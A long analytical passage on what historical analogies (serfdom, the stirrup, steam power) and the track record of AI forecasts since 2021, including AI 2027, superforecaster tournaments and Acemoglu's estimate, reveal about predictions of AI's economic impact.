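Domar took the idea from Russian history. From the mid-fifteenth century, Moscow fought long wars and paid its soldiers with estates. In the 1550s it began conquering the Volga valley, where the soil was better, and peasants moved there in large numbers. This left the soldiers with land but nobody to farm it, so they pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. Nineteenth-century Russian novelists still measured a landowner's wealth in "souls", meaning male serfs, and seldom mentioned acres.

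Domar's theory also describes how serfdom ends. An owner frees his serfs when free workers would leave him more, so serfs, Domar wrote, "become free provided they stay poor". If a serf produces 80 bushels and eats 40, the owner keeps 40. A free worker may produce 100, but if he can demand 70, the owner keeps only 30 and prefers the serf. Once the population has grown enough that free workers will accept 45, the owner can keep 55, so he frees his serfs.

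Domar tested this on western Europe and found that serfdom had indeed declined by 1300, when the land was crowded. "Let me stop here while I am still winning", he wrote, because the Black Death came next. From 1348 it killed a large part of the population and land became plentiful. By his reasoning, English lords should then have brought serfdom back, but they did not. Domar wondered whether they had turned to sheep, which need few workers, but exports of English wool fell by more than a quarter between 1350 and 1400. He admitted that his theory was of little use for this case and did not account for politics.

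The medieval historian M. M. Postan had explained the same event the opposite way, arguing that after the plague, lords competed for scarce tenants and had to offer them lower rents and more freedom. His explanation fits England but not Bohemia, Poland or eastern Germany, where lords responded to the shortage of people by tightening their control over peasants. Historians find a "second serfdom" there by the sixteenth century.

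Robert Brenner built his case on this contrast in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* (1976). The population had fallen across the whole continent, but peasants ended up free in some countries and unfree in others, so the fall cannot explain the difference. Brenner thought the balance of power between lords and peasants decided it. In the west, villagers had managed common fields together for centuries and had practice in resisting their lords. In much of the east, lords had organised settlement themselves, and the villages were weaker.

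This is a strong objection to any theory in which scarcity alone determines who is free. Brenner's alternative also has a weakness, because a historian who already knows who won can always say that the winners had more power. His explanation works only if there is evidence that they had that power before the struggle, so his point about villages is more useful than his general claim about class.

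Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's theory while holding politics constant, by comparing villages within Bohemia in 1757 that were all under the same laws. Where there was more land for each worker, lords extracted more forced labour, though the effect was modest. So scarce labour gives landowners a reason to use force, as Domar said, but whether they can depends on the state and the peasants. Someone who knew in 1350 only that labour was about to become scarce could not have forecast the result in any particular country.

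### The stirrup

In *Medieval Technology and Social Change* (1962), the American historian Lynn White offered another account of feudalism, arguing that the stirrup produced it. A rider without stirrups had to strike with the strength of his arm, but stirrups let him hold a lance against his body and hit with the weight of the charging horse. White thought that the Frankish ruler Charles Martel saw this in the early eighth century and wanted an army of such riders. In his account, horses and armour were expensive, so Martel seized land from the Church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback, and their descendants became the feudal nobility.

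Historians attacked almost every step of White's argument. In 1963 Peter Sawyer and Rodney Hilton accused him of technical determinism and of relying heavily on thin evidence. Bernard Bachrach argued in 1970 that Martel's campaigns were mostly sieges and fighting on foot, and that archaeologists had found few stirrups in Frankish graves of the time. Eleventh-century artists still showed horsemen throwing their lances or stabbing overarm, which suggests that the charge White described became common about three hundred years after Martel.

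White answered the charge of determinism by writing that a new device "merely opens a door", and he knew that the Anglo-Saxons had used stirrups without becoming feudal. But this concession removes most of what made the thesis exciting. If some peoples adopted the stirrup without becoming feudal, an observer could not have predicted from its arrival what kind of society would follow. White's story is still well known, and it has the form Lombrozo's students preferred, in which one small cause has many large effects.

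### Technofeudalism and bargaining power

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in *Technofeudalism* (2023) that capitalism is already over and that a kind of feudalism has replaced it. In his account, companies such as Amazon and Apple own "cloud capital", the networks and algorithms through which other people trade. They take rent from every seller, like a lord charging for the use of his land. Apple, for example, has charged commissions of up to 30 per cent in its app store. Ordinary users are "cloud serfs", who work for these companies unpaid by supplying data and posts.

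The comparison is partly right, because a seller who leaves Amazon loses most of its customers, which lets Amazon charge more than it could in an open market. But a seller is free to close its account, whereas a medieval lord could send men to bring a runaway back, and Bohemian lords fined or imprisoned those who left. The critic Evgeny Morozov objected in 2022, to earlier versions of the idea, that technology companies invest heavily and compete with one another, as capitalists do. Their current spending on data centres supports him, because a lord with a secure income from his peasants had no reason to build anything on that scale. Varoufakis can reply that he is describing a new system, not a return to the old one. In that case, though, the word "feudalism" only makes the system sound alarming, and he has to support his argument with evidence about platforms.

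A different part of the history is relevant to workers' fears about AI. A worker's bargaining power depends largely on what each side loses if the worker leaves. If software can do a clerk's whole job for £5,000 a year, no employer will pay a clerk much more than that for the same work, and a strike is no threat. Hand-loom weavers were in that position by 1830, but most other workers were not, because machines created new jobs that only people could do.

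Domar's theory does not support the idea that AI would bring back serfdom. In his theory, owners force people to work when workers are scarce and valuable, and AI that replaced human labour would make them plentiful. His reasoning suggests that workers would instead face the danger English villagers faced in 1300, when they were increasingly free but very poor, and income went to the owners of land, which was still scarce. With AI, the scarce assets might be chips, power stations or the models themselves. The comparison is limited because the poverty of 1300 came partly from a shortage of food, whereas AI might make most goods cheaper. Modern workers also have votes and a welfare state. Brenner's comparison suggests that such political facts could matter more than the technology, but it does not indicate which side would win.

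### Four lessons from one revolution

Recent writers have drawn different lessons from the industrial revolution. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) takes Crafts's findings to mean that AI's full effect will take time and that readers should be wary of predictions of both paradise and catastrophe. He expects AI to bring benefits sooner than earlier technologies, because computers did. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schlott (2026) finds the record reassuring and argues that technology has made lives better.

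Four days after Schlott's article appeared, Arnold Carton, a retired head of computing at a secondary school, drew the opposite lesson on the Northern Irish blog Slugger O'Toole. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels' Pause* (2026) that two generations of workers went through great upheaval for very little extra pay, and that later gains were no comfort to them. He used Allen's figures of 46 and 12 per cent, which exaggerate the gap if Crafts is right.

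Schlott and Carton could both be correct, because they are counting different people. Life improved immensely between 1760 and 1960, but a weaver aged forty in 1820 did not live to see it. The move to farming seems to have been similar over a much longer period, since skeletons suggest that early farmers were often shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. Such changes do not always harm the first generation, though, since vaccines and clean water helped the first people who got them.

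The historian Adam Tooze thinks the habit of historical comparison is itself misleading. In *Against historic normalization* (2026), he lists the comparisons people now make, including fascism, the nuclear arms race and the Cold War. He says each moves from uncertainty to a story with a reassuring ending, which the speaker usually leaves unstated. The Allies defeated fascism, and governments managed the arms race. He suspects people would not cite these stories so lightly if they ended in nightmares.

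His point fits Schlott and Kishtainy well. Carton seems to be a counterexample, since he meant to warn people. Yet even the name "Engels' pause" implies that things will improve, because a pause ends. Writers who compare AI with the industrial revolution are choosing an event whose survivors became rich, and nothing guarantees that AI will turn out that way.

Tooze's remedy, to think about what is radically new, has its own difficulties. Toffler and Schwab also told their readers that their times were unprecedented, and Toffler's best guesses were about computers, where he could follow an existing trend. People who give up comparisons still need some basis for their expectations, and they may rely on whichever story is most vivid. It seems better to keep the comparisons and examine them more closely.

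### Testing an analogy, with steam and AI as the example

A reader can examine any historical analogy in three steps:

1. State the mechanism that the two cases share, in words that mention neither of them.
2. List the differences that would change how the mechanism works, and ignore the rest.
3. Look at cases that the author did not choose, including technologies that spread quickly and ones that never spread at all.

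One claim is that AI will need decades to raise productivity much, because steam did. Steam was slow because engines were expensive to run for a long time, they were useful in only a few industries, and people had to rebuild their workplaces to get the full benefit. More generally, a technology pays off slowly when it is costly, narrow and hard to fit into existing work. The analogy holds to the extent that AI has these features.

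The price of AI has fallen much faster than the price of steam power did. In Manchester a steam horsepower cost £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and its cost didn't fall by 80 per cent until 1910. The price of a language model's answer of a fixed quality has fallen by more than that within a single year. AI has also spread more broadly. In 1870 almost half of Britain's steam power was still in mining and cotton, whereas AI reached programmers, lawyers, doctors and schoolchildren within a few years, over computers and networks they already had. It has done much less so far for people who work with their hands. Kishtainy relies on this limit when he says that AI would have to learn to poach eggs and cut hair before it could take over the economy, but that is a forecast about robots, which the history of steam can't support.

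Investment is also moving faster than it did with steam. In 1830, sixty years after Watt's patent, steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of Britain's capital. In *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, Tooze (2026) quotes the economist Stijn van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that American investment in data centres and related equipment will average 3.6 per cent of national income a year from 2025 to 2032. Spending does not guarantee use, as unused fibre-optic cable showed, but a shortage of machines is unlikely to hold AI back for sixty years.

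Steam and AI are most alike in that people have to reorganize work around them. A hospital that wants an AI system to read scans has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and perhaps change how it is paid. Cheap software doesn't make any of this quicker. Engineers improved steam engines slowly, partly because physicists did not understand heat properly until about 1850. AI, however, can help with research, including research on AI, and might also help to redesign the work around it. If it does both well, the delay could be much shorter than steam's.

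Writers on slow change usually pick steam, electricity and computers, but some technologies took hold faster and others never spread widely. Railways were faster, adding 0.16 points a year in their first twenty years by Crafts's own figures. They used the same source of power as the mills, but had a quicker effect because a railway company built its whole business around the engine from the start. Hybrid maize was faster still. In the 1930s, Iowa farmers went from planting it on about a tenth of their maize land to about nine tenths in roughly four years, since all they had to change was the seed. Nuclear power, which people in the 1950s expected to run ships, aircraft and homes, never spread far beyond power stations and some naval vessels. Steam, electricity and computers all succeeded in the end, so they can't show how likely success is.

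The cases that were not hand-picked support one part of the mechanism, the need to reorganise work, but they don't support any particular number of years. On this evidence, AI should raise productivity quickly in new companies organised around it and where people can put its output straight into an existing process, as a programmer can with a piece of code. It should do so slowly in hospitals, courts and schools. A forecaster who says the whole economy will change within five years has to explain what will speed up the hospitals. If the forecast is fifty years, the forecaster has to explain why new companies won't take the hospitals' business, as the railways took business from the canals.

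## How forecasts of AI made since 2021 have fared

Forecasts that AI will transform the economy depend partly on when machines will match people, and researchers have been getting that date wrong since the 1950s. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved a similar milestone to about 1994.

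Early AI forecasts were somewhat better than their reputation. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced the best-known quotations to their sources and found that some were exaggerated. Life magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42 per cent correctly expected machines to take more than fifty years to reach adult human intelligence. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

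*How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, about a third of which put it 16 to 25 years ahead. That is close enough to make a forecaster's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to check the prediction during the forecaster's career. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and these had clustered in roughly the same range.

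Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper also reported that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had mistaken a column recording how each prediction was justified for one recording who was an expert, which put Ray Kurzweil in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong recounted, 36 per cent of predictions still fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 per cent among researchers working on general AI and 27 per cent among other AI researchers.

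The clustering is a reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't prove them wrong. Somebody who says "twenty years" every year will eventually be right, and a prediction made in 2012 for 16 to 25 years ahead is for a date between 2028 and 2037. Public predictions also come from people who choose to make them, and the dates in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data, are roughly a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. A better test is to ask a fixed group the same questions and wait for the outcomes.

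### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular threats to humanity or superforecasters, generalists with top records in scored forecasting tournaments. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

Four of the 38 concerned how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the average probability that each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

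| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition maths problems (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a 10 per cent chance to something that happens, but four such cases out of four look like a mistake. The evidence for a mistake is a little weaker because the same improvement in language models produced all four results, so the superforecasters may have made one large error about how fast the models would improve rather than four separate ones.

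Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated progress in some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in each field, so they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

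Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were much more accurate than members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but no better than extending the trend.

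The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose views on the distant future to trust, but the most and least accurate participants gave similar estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side moved the other much after four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasion.

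### The pace of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has been graded for accuracy more thoroughly than any other narrative about AI, mostly by its own writers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In the story, AI takes over programming at leading companies early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured how fast events were moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. If a company in the scenario reaches a certain revenue twelve months after publication and a real company takes sixteen, the pace multiplier for that prediction is 12 ÷ 16, or 75 per cent. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65 per cent. The scenario has programming fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, that would take 32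 months, until December 2027, and superintelligence would follow in mid-2029. Because they expected growth in computing power to slow, they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion forecast in the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's writers judged most of its descriptive predictions correct, including that AI assistants able to order food or fill in a spreadsheet would appear in mid-2025 but struggle to find many users.

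The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. In the story, the best score rose from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5 per cent. AI also sped up research less than forecast, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had overestimated how much it was helping when they wrote the story.

The 65 per cent figure depends on several judgments. It is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. The figure also depends on how progress in programming is judged. The evaluation organisation METR tracks the length of programming task that AI can complete four times out of five. Progress on this measure ran at 104 per cent of the predicted pace on one curve and 66 per cent on another. There are two curves because the graph the forecasters first published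 contained an error. By July 2026 they thought the overall pace was nearer 75 per cent, which would move full automation of programming to about August 2027. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

Their own forecasts have also changed. The table gives each forecaster's median date for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The first two rows come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

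| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The ranges around these medians were wide. In August Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

Three months later the whole group revised its forecasts again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. The group inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put that measure five months ahead of the story. All of them now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35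 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A forecast date that is revised every few months can still be tested by scoring each version separately, and one result is already available. The model behind the August forecasts, even with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Either the model was much too slow or METR's estimate is too high, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. In August the forecasters had also found it encouraging that three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, so the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

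The predictions in *AI 2027* scored so far cover only the lead-up to superintelligence. The dates for its largest claims, about superintelligence and what governments and companies do about it, have not yet arrived.

### Two earlier narratives

Kokotajlo earned his reputation with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote that companies would tune large language models into chatbots that people enjoyed but found erratic, and that training the biggest models would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. He also expected the United States and China to fight over chips with export controls, and capable AI assistants to arrive by 2026. All of that was roughly right. He was wrong that excitement would fade in 2024, and he expected AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was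 already playing it well in 2022. He gave no probabilities, and much of the praise has come from LessWrong readers who shared his worries, so the story is better evidence of his foresight than of a method others could use.

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, observed that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about threefold a year. Better algorithms were adding a similar gain, for a combined tenfold increase each year. Extending these trends, he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's work by 2027.

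In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach calls this extrapolation unusually well calibrated. He marks eight predictions about technology and infrastructure as confirmed and eight about politics and the economy as false. One false prediction was that American companies would keep their methods secret and leave freely available models far behind, but the best Chinese open models are only months behind the leading ones. Aschenbrenner also thought a big technology company could be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic reached that figure in July, but only combined. Two other graders of the essay left much of the work to Claude, Anthropic's own model, so their verdicts on AI companies need some extra checking.

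The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, shows a similar split over a longer period. Its writers make about ten predictions a year and grade them a year later. They count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. If partial hits count as half, the predictions up to 2024 scored 75 per cent on products and company behaviour, but 38 per cent on both geopolitics and investment, which had only four predictions each. Many of the misses came true later than predicted. For example, the writers predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and this had happened by 2022.

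### What 421 people expected of 2025

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts. The group was mostly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. One might have expected such a group to exaggerate AI progress.

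| | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
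| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the test results well, except that they underestimated scores in computer security. They forecast only about half of actual revenue, partly because they started from an outdated figure, when the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024. Many of the forecasters who explained their reasoning also expected too little growth. They thought revenue would double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The forecasters greatly overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Those who thought machines would surpass people by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

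One group that expected more from AI than almost anyone else still underestimated how much people would pay for it. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a somewhat different pattern among users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, who underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated most other signs of progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones.

### Who was too slow, and who was too fast

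In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared the main groups of forecasters over eighteen months. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. When they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to eighteen.

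Todd counts himself among those who were wrong. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would solve 32 per cent of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He thinks he misread the shape of the curve. When a score grows at a steady percentage rate, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, and the next step after 20 is to 40, not 30. Forecasters who add the same number of points each year will keep underestimating progress until AI has solved nearly all of the test.

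AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everybody expected. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could date, because it would take a new idea. It was proved with AI in November 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had forecast progress of this kind in July 2025, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, called the forecast "pure fantasy".

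AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, their predictions for 32 milestones, made in a survey six years before ChatGPT's success, were about right overall.

In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about AI for the year. She reviewed them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and thought AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities may still turn out more accurate than that suggests. She gave five easier tasks an 80 per cent chance each and five harder ones 20 per cent each, which implies about five successes by the end of the year. By mid-August AI had clearly managed two, a game of Pokémon and a perfect score at the mathematical olympiad. It had arguably managed two more, a simple story game and research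 good enough for a top mathematics journal. It was still nowhere near organising a wedding for a hundred guests, which requires weeks of reliable dealings with caterers and relatives.

#### Company leaders and radiologists

Bold claims by famous people have the worst-looking record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five of its twelve forecasts by August and marked only one correct, the forecast about an olympiad gold medal. The misses included a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, and Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

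Five forecasts are too few to give a meaningful hit rate, and the scorecard covers the most attention-grabbing claims. Some verdicts also depend on who is grading. The scorecard counts Sam Altman of OpenAI as wrong for writing that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. By September 2025 programmers were paying Anthropic at a rate of $500 million a year for its coding agent, so a lenient grader could have marked him right. Amodei's forecast looks more early than wrong, since AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, though not everywhere else.

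In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. AI did become very good at reading some kinds of scan. But radiologists also advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and American hospitals were still short of them in 2025. Hinton said that year that he had been thinking only of reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Tetlock's experts defended their failed forecasts in the same way. The defence partly holds for Hinton's claim about reading scans, but not for his advice to stop training. Anyone who followed that advice in 2016 would have turned away from a well-paid career with plenty of work.

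### Test scores and the economy

Hinton combined a claim about what a machine could do with a claim about jobs. Forecasters since 2021 have mostly underestimated how much AI's abilities would improve, but the sceptics have so far been right that jobs would change slowly. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

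The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring economic usefulness than most tests. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for, such as design and data work. It measures the share of projects on which people judge an AI's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model and about 21 per cent for OpenAI's best model in the comparison.

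A sixteenfold rise in AI's success rate in about a year need not bring a similar rise in economic value. Suppose a firm has 100 projects that each cost $100 to give to a freelancer, and checking an AI's attempt costs $20. If the AI succeeds on 2.5 per cent of them, the firm pays $2,000 for checking and $9,750 for redoing the failures, a total of $11,750, compared with $10,000 without AI. At 41.3 per cent, it pays $7,870 in total and saves about a fifth. AI saves money here only when its success rate is above 20 per cent, because checking costs 20 per cent as much as the job. Until recently, almost none of the progress on this test would have shown up in a firm's accounts. The next few percentage points should show up much more quickly.

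Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, but it is still small relative to the whole economy. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $100 billion a year from customers worldwide, equal to about a third of one per cent of American national income. American output per hour grew faster in 2024 and 2025 than its average in the 2010s, but economists disagree about how much AI contributed. Unemployment was still below 5 per cent at the end of 2025. The strongest early sign of harm came from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), who found in payroll records that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to that of less exposed workers. Others point out that technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and that interest rates had risen, which would have hurt many of the same young people.

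#### Acemoglu's forecast

The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known cautious forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated the gain to the economy by multiplying the share of work that AI improves by the average saving on that work. Tasks that AI could affect made up about 20 per cent of work by value, and he took from another study that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI on 23 per cent of those within ten years, or about 4.6 per cent of all work. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27 per cent of labour costs, which comes to 14.4 per cent of total costs once machines and buildings are included. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 per cent over a decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year.

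Acemoglu's forecast runs until 2034, so nobody can judge it yet, but its inputs can be checked. According to Todd, people were using AI for about 5.7 per cent of work by the end of 2025, while his fellow forecasters had mostly expected 4 per cent. This is a looser measure than Acemoglu's, because an employee who asks a chatbot for help may save nothing, but in less than two years it passed the share he had allowed for ten. Acemoglu's estimate of the savings came from experiments with the chatbots of 2022 and 2023, which could not carry out a project on their own. Both inputs now look too low, and his total probably is too.

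The productivity figures can't yet confirm this. If AI had saved as much as Acemoglu assumed on all of that 5.7 per cent of work, productivity would be about 0.8 per cent higher than without AI. That is less than 0.3 points a year over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, and productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

Some optimistic forecasts are harder to check. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that AI could raise American productivity growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years once its use was widespread. Unlike Acemoglu, whose ten-year forecast began when he published it, they didn't say when the ten years would start, so slow growth today doesn't count against their forecast.

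## How much a poor record should count against a present AI narrative

One view is that the record of past forecasts can't help much in judging an AI narrative whose predicted dates have not yet passed, because disagreements about AI are really about philosophy. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, come close to this position.

### Transformationalists and sceptics

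Fisher and Severini ask whether advanced AI will transform society at all, leaving aside whether it would be good or bad. They call people who expect this "transformationalists" and people who doubt it sceptics, and they divide each camp by how sure its members are. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. In 1983 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge thought people could be surer that it would come than of how it would happen. Weak transformationalists think it is only likely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, expected it provided that present trends continued and superintelligence was technically possible.

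Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts, but use different curves. Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, argues that growth that looks exponential is usually the middle of an S-curve, which later levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected it to settle at about 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online. Strong sceptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can make meaningful forecasts so far ahead. Fisher and Severini put Acemoglu close to this group because he would not forecast more than ten years ahead.

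They trace the dispute to three questions:

1. Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and could they tell if they had?
2. Over what span of time can anyone usefully forecast technology?
3. Will innovation speed up, continue steadily or stall?

They write that the answers on offer "are not liable to scientific proof". That is true of almost any claim about the future, but evidence can still make one more or less likely.

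Whether a machine could really be intelligent may well have no scientific answer, but a transition narrative can be right without one. If software can do an accountant's work, the accountant's job is at risk whether or not the software understands tax. People can test which tasks AI can do, and the results bear on the sceptics' arguments. Fisher and Severini quote Acemoglu's argument that where nobody has good information about the right outcome, AI learns by copying people and so won't surpass them. AI has now proved theorems that defeated mathematicians for generations, which fits his argument because computers can check proofs. The argument still stands for work such as management, where success is hard to measure.

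Past forecasts partly show how far ahead people can predict. Short-range forecasts have been more accurate than long-range ones, and researchers have measured how fast errors grow in forecasts based on cost curves. Nobody can measure this for a kind of change that has happened only two or three times in history, so the claim is strongest for such changes.

Evidence on research productivity also bears on whether innovation will speed up. Fisher and Severini describe a contest between new ideas and bottlenecks, the slow-moving parts of the economy that hold back the rest. They cite an estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the same progress takes twice the effort. Sceptics can read this as a sign of coming stagnation, but believers can reply that research effort needs to grow only about 5.5 per cent a year to compensate, and that AI able to do research could supply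 much faster growth.

The paper's main conclusion is that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they must believe that machine intelligence is possible, that history will go on much as before, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. If these claims are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51 per cent. This is a good objection to calling the transformation inevitable but a weak one to calling it likely, since even a much lower probability could justify preparing.

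The list's requirements are also too strict. Steam never added much more than 0.4 percentage points a year to the growth of British output per worker, yet it helped to transform the country, so a transformation does not need exponential progress. A forecaster also does not need a theory of all human history to extend a trend in AI that began a few years ago. If nobody can forecast more than ten years ahead, strong sceptics cannot say that a transformation in twenty years is unlikely.

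### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate how long a fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons will live. The estimate will differ depending on whether the insurer uses data on fifty-year-olds, smokers or runners. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes, and there is no general rule for choosing the right one.

The same difficulty arises with a narrative in which AI matches the best human experts within two years and remakes the economy soon afterwards.

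| Reference class | What happened to its members | What a reader would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| All futurist predictions | Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein were right about a third to a half of the time overall, and 19 to 40 per cent of the time on social effects | Probably wrong, especially about society |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam, electricity and computers all changed the economy, after delays of about two decades to a century | Right about the scale, but decades too early |
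| Forecasts of AI since 2021 | Most were too low on test scores, while jobs and output changed slowly | Roughly right about ability, with little guidance on society |

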